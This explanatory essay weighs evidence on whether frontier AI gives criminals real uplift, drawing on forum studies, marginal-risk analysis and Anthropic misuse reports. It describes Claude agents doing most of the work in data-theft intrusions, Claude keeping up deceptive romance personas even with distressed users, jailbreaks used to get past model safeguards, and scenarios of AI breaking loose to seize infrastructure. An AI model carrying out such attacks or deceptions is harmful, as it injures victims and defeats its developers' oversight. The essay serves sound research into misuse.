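# Do Criminals Gain from Frontier AI, and Is That the Same Worry as Existential Risk?

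## What criminal uplift from AI means

Criminal uplift is the extra harm a person can do with an AI system, compared with the best alternative that person would actually have used. The term is used in debates about frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. People disagree about whether scammers, fraudsters and ordinary hackers can do meaningfully more damage with these models than without them. They also disagree about whether such crime is a separate, mundane harm or evidence about the risk that AI kills very many people or ends humanity's prospects.

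Some of the disagreement over whether criminals gain from frontier AI comes from looking at different criminals. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, drew on more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels. They found that AI had disrupted little and that unskilled offenders got less from AI coding tools than from scripts other people had already written. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company caught on its own service, and one of its headings reads "Sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because the forum posts cover ordinary offenders, while Anthropic picked its cases for being notable and warns that they are not typical.

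People also define "uplift" differently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) compares several definitions. The research organisation RAND counts any gain in human performance from access to AI. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, ties the term to bad actors carrying out harmful tasks. OpenAI rarely uses the term, and when it does, it means the change in a model's performance from one version to the next. A company using the term as OpenAI does could report uplift even if no human had got better at anything.

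Whether criminal uplift is the same worry as existential risk depends a lot on how someone imagines a catastrophe happening. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, separate vivid events, such as an engineered outbreak, from harms that build up through everyday use. They write about conversational AI, but the distinction also applies to crime. Someone who thinks societies can wear down might see a million romance scams as a path to catastrophe, while someone who pictures one terrible event will not. Hacking connects the two worries more directly because, as Hughes and colleagues note, many existential-risk scenarios have an AI system break loose and use hacking tools to seize infrastructure. They think the real threat from AI-assisted cybercrime looks quite different.

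### Compared with what

A claim of uplift always involves a comparison, even if unstated, with a counterfactual baseline, which is what the offender would have done and achieved without the AI. Someone who wants to send phishing emails, which trick people into handing over passwords or money, might otherwise have searched the web, bought a ready-made kit (a script, template, tool or service that one criminal sells or gives to another), paid somebody to do it, or lost interest. Almost any help from a chatbot looks large if the person would have lost interest, but the same help may add nothing if they would have used a good kit.

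The help can be information, labour or capability. Information means learning how a thing is done, labour means doing the same work more cheaply or faster, and capability means doing what the person could not have done at all. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) similarly distinguishes "capability uplift", where better skills let more people launch sophisticated attacks, from "throughput uplift", where attacks get faster and more numerous. Information is the easiest of the three to test, since a researcher can put questions to a model and have experts grade the answers. It may also matter least, because somebody who knows how a romance scam works still has to spend weeks writing to the victim.

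Whether AI gives an offender cheaper labour or a new capability depends partly on the offender's budget, even when the model and the task are the same. Rodriguez and colleagues point out that finding a zero-day, a software flaw that defenders do not yet know about, can take months of expert research. If AI did a large part of that work, a group that already employs the experts would get cheaper labour, while a lone offender who could never have paid for those months would gain a new capability.

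Researchers usually measure uplift in a trial by giving one group an AI model and a control group ordinary internet access, but it is hard to keep the control group from using AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models, notes that search engines now have AI built in and that participants can use a chatbot at home. If AI helps at all, using it improves the control group's results and makes the measured uplift too small.

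### One offender or all of them

Per-user uplift is the gain in success for one person who makes the attempt either way. Population uplift is the change in the total number of successful crimes, including crimes by people who would not otherwise have tried. With invented numbers:

- A thousand fraudsters make one attempt each and 20 succeed; with AI, 30 succeed, a per-user uplift of one extra success per hundred attempts.
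- AI also tempts in 2,000 newcomers, of whom 40 succeed, so the population uplift is 50 extra crimes.

A trial that assigns everyone to attempt a task can measure whether AI helps them do it, but not whether AI leads more people to try. It could therefore find no difference between the groups even if AI were causing a real rise in crime. Swartz, Marwick and Larson (2025) write in *Scam GPT* that AI makes scamming "easier, faster, and more accessible". "Accessible" is a claim about who takes part, so it needs different evidence from the other two.

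The research organisation SaferAI has put this into a formula. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, treat the expected yearly harm from a given type of attack as a product of four factors:

$$H = N \times a \times p \times d$$

Here $N$ is the number of people who carry out that type of attack, $a$ the number of attempts each makes in a year, $p$ the chance that an attempt succeeds, and $d$ the damage when it does. Per-user uplift, in the narrow sense above, is a rise in $p$. The companion paper *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) explains why $N$ and $a$ are estimated separately. AI can raise $N$ by giving more people, including less sophisticated ones, a reason to attack, and it can raise $a$ by letting each attacker work faster.

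Because the factors multiply, a 20% rise in each of the four slightly more than doubles the harm ($1.2^4 \approx 2.07$), though no single rise would look alarming. But the simple product can overstate the harm. Newcomers are probably worse at crime than the people already in it, which lowers the average $p$. Criminals also compete with each other. The account of criminal innovation that Hughes and colleagues use includes saturation, the point at which rivalry over limited resources stops a line of crime from growing.

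### The stages of a fraud

The chance of success, $p$, covers a sequence of work. To test whether models help with fraud, the AI Security Institute divided that sequence into six stages. In *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026) derived the stages from UK fraud law and past incidents, then checked them with police and policy experts. A romance scam, in which a fraudster courts someone online and then asks for money, shows how the stages fit together. These scams cost British victims about £106 million a year.

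A fraud begins with planning, when the fraudster chooses an aim, a method and a kind of victim, and gathers the tools. The next stage is reconnaissance, when the fraudster learns about the target, whether a person or a group, and where they are vulnerable. In the falsification stage, the fraudster builds a false identity, with profiles and perhaps documents or websites to support it. Engagement runs from the first message through the building of trust to the request for money. It can be by far the longest stage of a romance scam, but it may be over quickly in a CEO scam, where the fraudster poses as an executive and tells an employee to make a payment. Evasion happens at the same time, as the fraudster learns what sets off alerts and changes behaviour to look legitimate. The last stage is scaling, when the operation targets more people through more channels.

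The list omits cash-out, the step that turns stolen money or data into funds the criminal can safely spend. The omission makes sense for the institute's purpose, since its stages mark the points at which a criminal might look for information. The law behind the model may also have played a part, because the UK offence of fraud by false representation requires an intention to gain or to cause loss, whether or not any money arrives. But getting the money is the fraudster's whole purpose. Hughes and colleagues list cashing out, along with administration and customer management, among the "boring" logistical work that many criminal businesses must automate before they can grow. Police and payment firms work to make cashing out harder.

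So help at one stage doesn't necessarily lead to more successful fraud. Better messages will gain a group very little if it can already find and persuade more victims than it can collect from, but they could gain it a lot if persuasion takes up all its time.

### Kinds of offender

The baseline depends on who the offender is. The AI Security Institute's tests use three profiles: an individual with few technical skills, an individual who knows programming or security, and an organised group with specialised roles.

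Novices had help long before chatbots, though people who worry about AI "lowering the barrier" usually picture a novice working alone. Hughes and colleagues describe how, from the 1990s on, beginners started out with other people's tools, which they barely understood, and how sellers later moved from tools to finished services with support. Without AI, a novice would often buy one of these instead. Other novices may do nothing without AI because they would never look for a seller, and only population uplift counts AI's effect on them.

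Like programmers, skilled individuals benefit more from having a model do work for them than from learning from it. An organised group can hire people to do what its members can't, so for the group AI is an alternative to paying wages. RAND's scale for hacking operations, which the SaferAI papers use, covers a wider range, from OC1 for amateurs to OC5 for the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Everyday criminals are mostly towards the lower end.

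Scam compounds, where a criminal business houses large numbers of workers to run scams, need separate treatment. Many of the workers are victims themselves. The podcast episode *Gotcha! ScamGPT w/ Lana Swartz & Alice Marwick* describes human traffickers exploiting scammers in operations that now use generative AI to grow and speed up. Coerced labour is already cheap, so AI may save little money per message. The operators could gain more from its fluency in languages the workers do not speak.

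### Everyday crime, catastrophe and extinction

Everyday crime means fraud, scams, theft, extortion and routine hacking for money, as opposed to attacks meant to kill on a large scale. Catastrophic risk is the risk of an event or chain of events that kills very many people or does damage on a national or global scale. Existential risk is the narrower risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The Black Death, which may have killed a third of Europe's population, was a catastrophe but not an existential one, because humanity recovered.

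Everyday crime differs from catastrophe in how much damage each incident does, not in total cost. One estimate that Murray, Quarks and colleagues cite puts the damage from cybercrime in the hundreds of billions of dollars, more than most disasters cost. Cybercrime still counts as everyday crime because it consists of many separate thefts, each of which a society can absorb. Some cases are harder to classify, such as a gang that locks a hospital network's files for ransom. It wants money, like any other extortionist, but could do damage on a national scale.

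### Marginal risk

Fraud was a large industry before generative AI, so the existence of AI-assisted fraud shows little about what AI has added. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) address this problem for open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter outside the developer's control. They count harm against a model only to the extent that it exceeds what existing tools and defences already allow. They call this excess "marginal risk".

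An analyst following the method identifies the threat and who is behind it, then works out how much of that harm already happens and which defences already limit it. The analyst then examines the evidence that the model adds to the harm, assesses how easily defenders could respond, and states the assumptions. Existing defences can limit AI-enabled crime too. Email filters, for example, work on phishing messages whether a person or a model wrote them, so a large increase in machine-written messages does not necessarily produce an equally large increase in victims.

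Kapoor and colleagues examined two cases in detail and reached opposite conclusions about the marginal risk from open models. They judged the risk low for finding software flaws, because attackers and defenders had long had free, automated tools for doing so. That judgement applied to the models of early 2024 and assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. They found the risk considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. Photoshop could already produce such images, but open image models let people with no skill make them, and plausible defences were weak. AI can therefore add risk even when an older tool can do the same job, because the older tool may have been too much trouble for most people to use.

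They also checked seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six, though they added that this did not make the studies wrong. People on both sides of the argument about crime tend to forget that a gap in the evidence for marginal risk is not evidence that the risk is low.

Expressing marginal risk as a percentage can be misleading. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that a 5% increase in fatal heart attacks is far worse than a 5% increase in fatal shark attacks. Fraud is common, like heart attacks, so a small percentage uplift could mean a great many victims.

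The baseline can also drift. A developer may compare a new model with a world that has no modern AI, or with the riskiest models already on the market. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers are inconsistent about which they mean, and warns that under the second comparison each release can look safe while the total danger keeps growing. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) report in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that by October 2025 at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred to risk relative to competitors' models. They doubt that an airline could persuade its regulator to relax the rules because a rival had killed more passengers.

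The method fits everyday crime better than existential risk. Kapoor and colleagues leave AI takeover scenarios out of their analysis, and Murray, Barrett and colleagues note that loss-of-control scenarios have no baseline in the usual sense. An analyst can subtract the phishing that happened before AI, but there is no earlier record of AI takeovers to subtract, so all of the takeover risk, whatever its size, is marginal risk.

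## The view that AI has changed little for most criminals

Hughes and colleagues make the fullest case that AI has changed little for most criminals. They published their forum study in March 2026 and later added data up to 10 July. They argue that a lack of technical skill rarely held criminals back. If they are right, AI that writes code or explains hacking removes an obstacle that most offenders had already found a way around.

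### A trade that copies

Hughes and colleagues treat a criminal group as a small technology start-up. It needs customers, working servers and a way to make a profit, but nobody invests in it, rivals may rob it, the police may arrest its staff, and legitimate software companies hire away its programmers. Inventing things is therefore rarely profitable. Universities, security companies and government agencies produce most new attack techniques and find most new classes of software flaw, and criminals adapt what they can. Criminals innovate mainly on the business side, such as in choosing which legitimate service to misuse and how to organise the work.

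Cybercrime also requires less technical skill than it once did. In the 1980s, hackers usually built their own tools. Since the 2000s, specialists have divided up the work of a single crime. One group breaks into computers, another rents out networks of hijacked machines, and low-paid staff with almost no technical knowledge run the automated parts.

The paper uses an existing six-stage account of how a new kind of cybercrime grows to work out where AI could matter. Certain preconditions must exist, and then people must overcome barriers to entry, such as a lack of skill. Those who get in look for a way to scale up and run into bottlenecks. They keep expanding while defenders are absent or ineffective, until the market is saturated. Coding help mostly affects the barriers to entry, which ready-made kits had already lowered. It helps much less when a platform keeps deleting someone's fake accounts.

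For the same reason, the authors are wary of laboratory demonstrations in which skilled researchers get a model to do something criminal. They compare these to Rowhammer, an attack that corrupts a computer's memory by repeatedly accessing neighbouring cells. It works in the laboratory, but criminals largely ignore it. A script that has worked for years usually costs less than a clever method that somebody has to keep running. This is a good argument about what criminals will choose at today's prices, but it's less reassuring about the future, since criminals have often bought services they could never have built themselves.

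### Two possible futures

Hughes and colleagues compare their evidence with two hypothetical futures. In one, the "Stand-Alone Complex" (a name from the anime series *Ghost in the Shell*), AI agents, which carry out long series of actions by themselves, become reliable enough for somebody to sell a packaged system that does the work of a criminal gang. A buyer with no staff could start it and collect the income. People would still have to maintain the tools, and buyers would soon compete for the same hijacked computers, hosting and customers.

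"Vibercrime" is a much smaller change that leaves criminals' business models as they are. The name comes from "vibe coding", where someone describes a program in ordinary language and a model writes it. Skilled criminals become somewhat more productive, though they lose some time checking the model's work. Beginners can get started more easily, and many of them sell shoddy products that run on code they don't understand.

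Vibercrime would still produce population uplift if beginners succeeded at anything. Hughes and colleagues report that beginners have gained little, so by their account much of even the smaller scenario hasn't happened.

### What the researchers read

The threads come from CrimeBB, a collection of forum and chat posts that the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre maintains. The researchers searched it for AI terms and product names and kept the 97,895 threads that began between November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and 10 December 2025. Software sorted these into 122 topics, 11 of which concerned AI. The researchers never counted more than 100 threads in a month within those 11 topics. The true number was probably higher, because the software left 43.7% of threads without a topic in a test set from AI-themed boards.

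The main findings come from reading a qualitative sample of 3,203 threads: 300 drawn at random, another 300 spread across the topics, and 2,603 that a language model had picked out as relating to vibe coding or AI-assisted hacking. One researcher also read more than 20,000 further discussions. The language model had labelled 106 threads, about 0.1% of the total, as cases where AI helped someone overcome a barrier. Such a low figure would support the sceptics, but the researchers refused to use it because, when they read the threads, they found that the model had nearly always chosen the wrong label.

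This study records what offenders tell each other about AI, what they complain about, and what they try to buy and sell. It doesn't compare criminals who had AI with similar criminals who didn't, so it doesn't measure uplift directly.

### Beginners and coders

Beginners who tried to use AI for hacking mostly failed. People who could already program found it useful for small, generic tasks, and the successes they described were usually in a day job or hobby. One forum member had spent an hour trying ten scripts for sorting email before ChatGPT wrote one that worked the first time. Members repeatedly said that you had to know enough about code to see which part had broken. When somebody posted an AI-assisted method for hiding malware from antivirus software, a more experienced member suggested that it would pose little challenge to defenders.

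Hughes and colleagues found no credible account of a member using AI to discover a new vulnerability or meaningfully improve malicious code. They also found no serious malware for sale that contained a language model. Skilled members saved time when looking up error messages and syntax, but spent some of that time checking what the model had written.

The authors also doubt that chatbots will replace the forums as a place where hackers learn. Many beginners come for company and to feel part of a scene, which they don't want from a machine. That seems true of the people on the forums. But someone who would happily learn alone from a chatbot has less reason to join a forum, so this sample is bound to underrepresent such people.

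Part of the argument relies on a comparison with legitimate software development, where AI also seemed to help experts more than novices. Hughes and colleagues cite an experiment from early 2025 in which developers took 19% longer with AI tools, though they had expected to work faster. That evidence is now old, and the comparison also implies that if AI transforms ordinary programming, it should transform criminal programming too, probably after a delay.

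A second study supports the main finding with different data. Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026), in *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI*, worked with Flare Systems, a company that monitors criminal forums. They searched for discussions of malicious AI use between January and July 2025 and kept 163 of the 12,707 threads they found. Those threads contained 2,264 messages from 1,661 contributors on 21 forums. They left out threads about sexual imagery, dubious crypto-trading bots and bare lists of free tools. They included elite forums that vet their members or admit them only by invitation, whereas Hughes and colleagues sampled forums that anyone can join.

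Dupont and colleagues concluded that criminal use of AI was still at the "experimental curiosity stage". A small core of innovators was trying things out and arguing about which uses were worth the effort. The researchers rated 31.9% of the conversations as technically expert, so ignorance alone doesn't explain the hesitation. Some members thought AI-written code was unreliable. Others worried that AI companies would pass their chats to the police, or that a criminal AI service might be a trap or steal from its users. Members generally thought AI was more promising for fraud than for malware.

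One experienced programmer in Dupont and colleagues' data insisted that good malware still took advanced knowledge, then wondered whether saying so was just a way of protecting a job. Skilled coders have a motive to play down a tool that might replace them, and their opinions carry weight on a forum. Sellers of AI tools, meanwhile, have a motive to exaggerate what the tools can do. Some of the posters may not be criminals at all, since security analysts join these forums under false identities and have to post to stay credible.

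### The market in criminal chatbots

"Dark AI" is a label for chatbots that sellers advertise as free of safeguards or specially trained for crime. The best known, WormGPT, appeared in 2023 and attracted a lot of press coverage and many imitators. Dupont and colleagues counted 27 such products in 50 threads, but 21 came up only once or twice.

Hughes and colleagues saw plenty of excitement about these products but very little sign that they worked. Forum members asked for free access, speculated about the future of hacking, or reported that the tools couldn't produce usable code without a lot of expert help. In 2024, people who said they ran one much-publicised product told a forum that it was just an unrestricted ChatGPT, and complained that journalists had made it sound special. Talk of Dark AI then declined, and members looked instead for jailbreaks, which are ways to get a mainstream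 model to ignore its safeguards.

Xanthorox, one of the surviving criminal AI products, costs $300 a month, and its seller claims to run an uncensored model on private machines. In *An Update on the State of Criminal AI*, Ciancaglini and Sancho, researchers at the security company Trend Micro, found strong signs that it actually passes customers' requests to one or more mainstream models from companies such as Google. They also found a copycat WormGPT site that was seeking investment and claimed to have already raised more than $3 million, a figure they distrust. At the end of 2025, they knew of no home-grown criminal model running on criminals' own infrastructure. Training a competitive model takes enormous resources, and ReliaQuest, another security company, judges that criminals do better by abusing existing AI products than by building their own.

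Criminals may still gain from AI despite the failure of these products, since they don't need WormGPT if ordinary Claude or ChatGPT will do the job. Ben Collier, who co-wrote the forum study, made this point at a London conference covered in Computer Weekly's *Cyber experts take an optimistic view of AI-powered hacking*. He said most of the coding in cybercrime is the same administration and basic engineering that any small start-up needs, so many offenders can get real use out of Claude without bypassing its safeguards.

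Ciancaglini and Sancho looked at the same weak market and concluded that the barrier to entry "has collapsed". Their employer sells defences against crime, so their conclusion calls for caution, but it has some basis, since a beginner can still rent a repackaged mainstream model. However, the beginners in the forum data who tried such tools were mostly disappointed, and if the barrier were low, at least some should have been pleased.

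### Where AI has caught on

AI has made a difference in schemes that earn very little each time and so depend on volume. The clearest case is search-engine spam, in which spammers fill websites with text, push the pages up Google's rankings and collect advertising money. From 2024, forum members complained that their income was falling, partly because people were asking chatbots instead of searching, and partly because Google had begun to put AI summaries above its results. They responded by using AI to produce more pages, but described still having to do a lot of manual work to keep Google from marking them as junk. Other members sold AI-written e-books. Schemes like this often bring in only a few hundred dollars a week. Some members have started trying to influence what chatbots recommend, which suits people who already run large numbers of fake accounts.

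Bot operators use AI to make automated accounts look human. Hughes and colleagues consider this capability important because many defences detect repeated patterns, and a model can keep varying its wording. Existing filters can handle many more messages only if they can still recognise them.

In romance schemes and faked sexual chat, offenders use AI to talk to more people at once, to make fewer conversations more convincing, and to get fake profiles past identity checks. One forum member claimed to answer victims in a cloned voice and to hold a live video call with a false face if a victim insisted. Others thought the business prospects were poor. In a 2023 thread about AI-generated influencers, one member predicted that if 5,000 people on the forum copied the idea, 4,995 would fail.

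These markets were crowded before AI, and AI has made them more crowded. Forum members said that potential victims had grown suspicious of anything that looked automated, and that some lonely people now talked to chatbots instead. A few sellers were going back to human conversation, for which they could charge more.

Saturation limits criminals' earnings but may not limit the harm to victims. Suppose a thousand scammers each send twice as many messages, and each message becomes half as likely to work. Their income stays flat and they complain on the forums, while the public deals with twice as many attempts. If the success rate falls by only a third, the number of victims rises by a third, but the extra money may still disappoint scammers if each victim pays less or more scammers are sharing it. Scammers' forum posts are therefore good evidence of how well they are doing, but poor evidence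 of how much harm they cause.

Hughes and colleagues consider AI-enabled harassment, especially of women, a more urgent problem than anything AI has done for traditional cybercrime. One service in their data was selling fake nude pictures of real women for a dollar each in 2023.

### What changed in 2026

The extended sample runs to 10 July 2026 and contains 175,290 threads. The researchers read 575 of them for the update. The sample grew by more than 77,000 threads in seven months, compared with fewer than 98,000 in the previous three years. Unless the scope of the collection also grew, criminals are talking about AI much more than they used to.

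In January they began using Claude for coding in large numbers, at about the same time as the legitimate software industry. As before, they used it mainly for ordinary programming around the business, and newcomers still complained that they couldn't get anything useful out of it. Many also began to complain about "technical debt", meaning code that works at first but gets harder to maintain. Some began using agents, mostly for dull maintenance and for running bots. Members discussed mobile phone farms much more often, because real phones help fake accounts get past platforms' device checks.

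The paper describes the gain from AI coding as "a new baseline rather than a gold rush". Forum members would announce that they had finished software with AI's help, then complain that they couldn't make money from it. Prices for programming work on the forums fell. In a typical thread about personal finances, members talked about topping up their fraud income with low-paid manual work.

All this led Hughes and colleagues to narrow their claim. In the peer-reviewed version, which used data only up to the end of 2025, they wrote that even bemoaning the rise of the "vibercriminal" might overstate the disruption so far. The revised version describes "disruptive adoption" in logistics and automation, especially in bot farming, first messages to victims, and social frauds. They still deny any major structural change in hacking. Anyone who cites the study to show that AI has done little for fraudsters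 is relying on the older, stronger wording.

*AI in the underground*, from the security company Sophos, similarly describes curiosity, unverified boasts and basic requests for help on the forums in early 2026. It also describes scepticism about Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic withheld from general release because of its hacking ability. But since January, Sophos' researchers have also seen more offers to hire or partner with people who can put AI to work for others. Beginners who can't use AI well may therefore soon be able to pay others to use it for them.

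AI could also increase crime without making anyone better at it. Forum members worried about losing their legitimate IT jobs, and the University of Edinburgh's *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals* warns that such losses could push them and others further into crime.

### What the forums could miss

Open forums are a poor place to look for organised fraud. Hughes and colleagues say they have little direct view of it, and they suspect that deepfake fraud against companies is confined to more professional operations. Lancaster University's *UK law enforcement inadequately equipped to tackle AI-enabled crime* presents a joint report with the Alan Turing Institute. The report describes criminal use as still at an early stage but finds a "substantial acceleration", with financial crime among the clearest examples. Dupont and colleagues studied invitation-only forums, which give some evidence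 about skilled hackers but probably less about scam compounds, whose managers have workers on site and little reason to ask strangers for advice. The evidence of little change is therefore strongest for small-time hackers and weakest for large fraud operations.

Criminals who use AI successfully might also keep quiet about it. Hughes and colleagues reply that such secrets tend to end up for sale. If AI gave hackers a real advantage, they argue, somebody would be selling tools, guides or services, and anyone who could prove that a method worked would gain status and customers. The forums are still large, active markets, so the researchers would expect to see such offers there even if the innovation happened elsewhere.

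The reply works well for anything difficult enough to be worth selling, such as a reliable way to find new vulnerabilities, but less well for things any subscriber can do. When members asked for certain AI-driven bots, others told them to use the mainstream companies' own agents, and no market developed. Those tools were too easily available to sell, so the lack of a market doesn't show that they were useless.

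A drop in discussion can even be a sign of success. Threads about automated article writing peaked early and then declined steadily, and the authors themselves conclude that spammers had worked out what to do and no longer needed to discuss it. They can reasonably answer that spammers first went through a period of openly swapping methods, which hackers haven't done. But offenders who work in private would skip that period, and a search for AI terms will find less and less as AI becomes too ordinary to mention.

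Flashpoint (2026), a company that sells intelligence about such groups, claims that this move out of sight has already happened. It says that in the first half of 2026 criminals could run specially trained or jailbroken models on their own machines and no longer had to consult developers or buy access on public forums. If that were generally true, forum studies would be missing the most important users. But forum members described local models as slower and much weaker than commercial ones, and the Trend Micro researchers found no home-grown criminal models a few months earlier. Open-weight models improve quickly, though, so those complaints may not hold for long.

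The forum data also stop in July 2026, and adoption lags behind ability. At the same London conference, according to Computer Weekly, the AI Security Institute's interim director, Adam Beaumont, described a model that completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, work that would take a skilled professional about 20 hours. Hughes and colleagues would answer that a laboratory result doesn't show what criminals will do with a model, and so far the forum data support that view. But they think new criminal markets may be missing because most legitimate firms haven't yet managed to automate whole jobs with agents, and they expect such markets to emerge if firms succeed.

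## The view that AI already makes criminals more capable

The best evidence that AI makes criminals more capable comes from AI companies' records of what criminals ask models to do, rather than from what criminals tell each other on forums. Anthropic's September 2026 report covers operations that the company shut down between December 2025 and August 2026, including some run by data thieves, state spies, propagandists and political activists. Anthropic concluded that AI "has collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between well-funded state operations and individuals. CyberScoop, a security news site, took this to mean that state hackers had lost their skill advantage over lone criminals.

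### Speed, scale and depth

Anthropic defines uplift as "how much more harm was caused with AI versus without AI" and looks for it in the speed, scale and depth of an operation. It doesn't formally define these terms, but in its examples speed is mostly the time from first access to theft, scale is the number of targets an operator can handle, and depth is roughly how far the operator gets into a victim's systems. In SaferAI's formula, speed and scale would mostly raise the number of attempts per attacker, and depth would raise the damage from each success. Anthropic also says in a heading that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers, meaning that people who couldn't mount such attacks before now can. That would raise the number of attackers.

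AI can make criminals more capable without inventing new kinds of attack. Anthropic says the operations it saw relied on familiar methods, such as stolen passwords, unpatched equipment and phishing, and that AI changed what those methods cost. Suppose that breaking into a small company takes $20,000 worth of skilled work and brings in $10,000 on average. The attack would lose money. If AI cuts the cost of the work to $2,000, the same attack becomes profitable, even though it is no more sophisticated and brings in no more money. Shao (2026), in *Anthropic report says AI agents could make more companies worth hacking*, treated this effect as the main news.

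The forum researchers' main objection does not refute the cost argument. Even if a lack of skill rarely stopped anyone from becoming a criminal, cheaper labour could still let criminals target more victims.

### The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates

Anthropic's main criminal example involves suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data in bulk and threatening to publish it unless the owner pays. The affiliates, whom Anthropic tracks as GTG-50014, seemed to work separately and with their own tools, but in much the same way. They gathered login details on a huge scale, tested which ones worked, used those to break in and looked for customer data. Then they sold what they found or demanded a ransom for it.

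AI did much of the work in between. Operators gave Claude a broad goal, such as retrieving data from a set of systems. Claude examined the systems, wrote and ran the programs it needed, summarised the results and kept going until it had finished. Operators often didn't understand the systems they were robbing. One affiliate broke into a company that supplies software to other businesses and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. In about 34 hours, the same affiliate then copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, covering over 40 companies. These tokens let a program into an account without a password. AI agents did nearly all of this work.

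Other break-ins took less time. In one, the attackers went from a single stolen developer login to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. The victims included an airline, where the attackers reached systems holding tens of millions of passenger records, and a technology provider that lost more than a terabyte of data. The affiliates also stole AI access keys from companies they broke into, and used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations at its owner's expense.

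People still chose the targets, reviewed what the agents found and turned it into money. One French-speaking operator ran a shop for stolen card details, with a map of the cardholders' addresses, but carelessly left parts of the operation's own infrastructure exposed. Another attacker claimed to have collected $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies' reward schemes for reporting security flaws, while extorting the same companies.

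This case better supports the claim that AI makes attacks faster and larger than the claim that attackers no longer need to be sophisticated. Anthropic calls these offenders "advanced threat actors", and ShinyHunters was already known for large thefts. The theft that reached the most organisations was a separate breach, and it wasn't the most automated. An attacker exploited a flaw at a software vendor and took data from thousands of its customers, with Claude helping the attacker understand the vendor's systems and build tools for copying data. Anthropic warns against equating autonomy with harm, and notes that a human directed every step in several of the most serious compromises.

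A French-speaking activist whom Anthropic calls GTG-50029 is a better example of a criminal made more capable by AI. In spring 2026 the activist attacked European political parties, media organisations and think tanks, using stolen AI keys. The activist listed 42 targets and broke into at least 14, in some cases through a previously undocumented software flaw that Claude helped turn into a working attack. The activist also built a search engine that let anyone look up supporters of a political movement by name in tens of millions of stolen records.

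This may have been a new capability for one person working alone, although Anthropic doesn't establish what the activist could do beforehand. The activist's motive was political, but a thief could use the same methods.

### A dating service full of invented people

Anthropic's section on scams and fraud covers a single operation. A China-based studio built more than 20 dating apps for American users and filled them with AI personas, while advertising the service as fully human. Anthropic counted more than 4,700 personas, which talked to at least 25,000 people during two weeks in April 2026. Users got a limited number of messages and matches and bought more with in-app coins, so the studio could make money just by keeping conversations going.

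Claude produced about 2.36 million messages in those two weeks, or roughly 170,000 a day. If a paid worker could write 1,000 messages a day, the studio would have needed about 170 people working every day. Few of the other cases show as directly how much labour AI can replace.

Yet the studio still hired gig workers, to whom about a quarter of the profiles belonged. They made live video calls and followed users back on social media so that anyone with doubts could see a real person. Another company's model suggested three replies at a time, and the workers only had to tap one. Anthropic says the case reflects both "the reach and the limitations" of AI in fraud.

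The studio's instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary companion app, and no single conversation revealed the deception or the charges. Claude stayed in character in nearly every exchange Anthropic sampled, including some in which users told it about a serious illness or acute distress.

The scheme fits the forum evidence that AI helps most when offenders make a little money from each of many contacts. The studio also didn't have to persuade victims to send a large sum to a stranger, which is a difficult part of the usual romance scam. Anthropic doesn't say how much the users spent in total, so the figures measure how many people the studio reached, not how much they lost.

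### What changed in a year

Criminals were already having Claude carry out attacks in 2025. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), published that August, describes an extortionist who may have hit at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. Claude scanned thousands of remote-access points for weaknesses and helped the extortionist move through victims' networks. It also used stolen financial records to estimate how much each victim might pay, and wrote ransom notes demanding between $75,000 and $500,000.

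In another case from the same report, a UK-based seller offered ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay, for $400 to $1,200. Anthropic judged that the seller couldn't have written the encryption or the features for avoiding detection without Claude. AI could therefore reach ordinary criminals through the ready-made kits they already buy, even if they don't use AI themselves or know that it wrote the product. Sellers have little reason to mention it, so researchers who search forums for AI terms could miss such sales. Anthropic reported the prices and adverts but didn't say how many people bought the software or used it on anyone.

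The best evidence in the 2025 report that AI let people do something new is a different kind of fraud, in which North Korean workers use false identities to get remote jobs at foreign technology companies and earn money for the state. The regime used to train such workers for years, which limited how many it could send. Anthropic found workers who seemed unable to write basic code or a professional message without Claude, but passed technical interviews and kept their jobs. About 80% of their activity on Claude looked like work for a current employer. If Anthropic is right about their skills, AI removed the need for the years of training.

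Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that malicious users in March 2025 were still copying and pasting from chatbot conversations. By that September, the company had seen one operation that was more autonomous than any earlier misuse. A year later, Anthropic was describing similar methods among unconnected spies, thieves and activists, some of whom had downloaded publicly available frameworks for running teams of hacking agents. One Russian-speaking thief, known for breaking into hotel booking and financial technology platforms, attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days with slight variations on one method. The thief wanted access to an unreleased Claude model but never got it.

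The increase from 17 organisations in 2025 to 200 in 2026 doesn't show how fast this kind of crime is growing, because the 17 were separate targets, while the 200 had all left data with the same supplier. Anthropic probably also had more users to monitor and more practice at catching those who misused its models. A firmer sign of change is that several unrelated groups were doing in 2026 what had looked remarkable when one extortionist did it in 2025.

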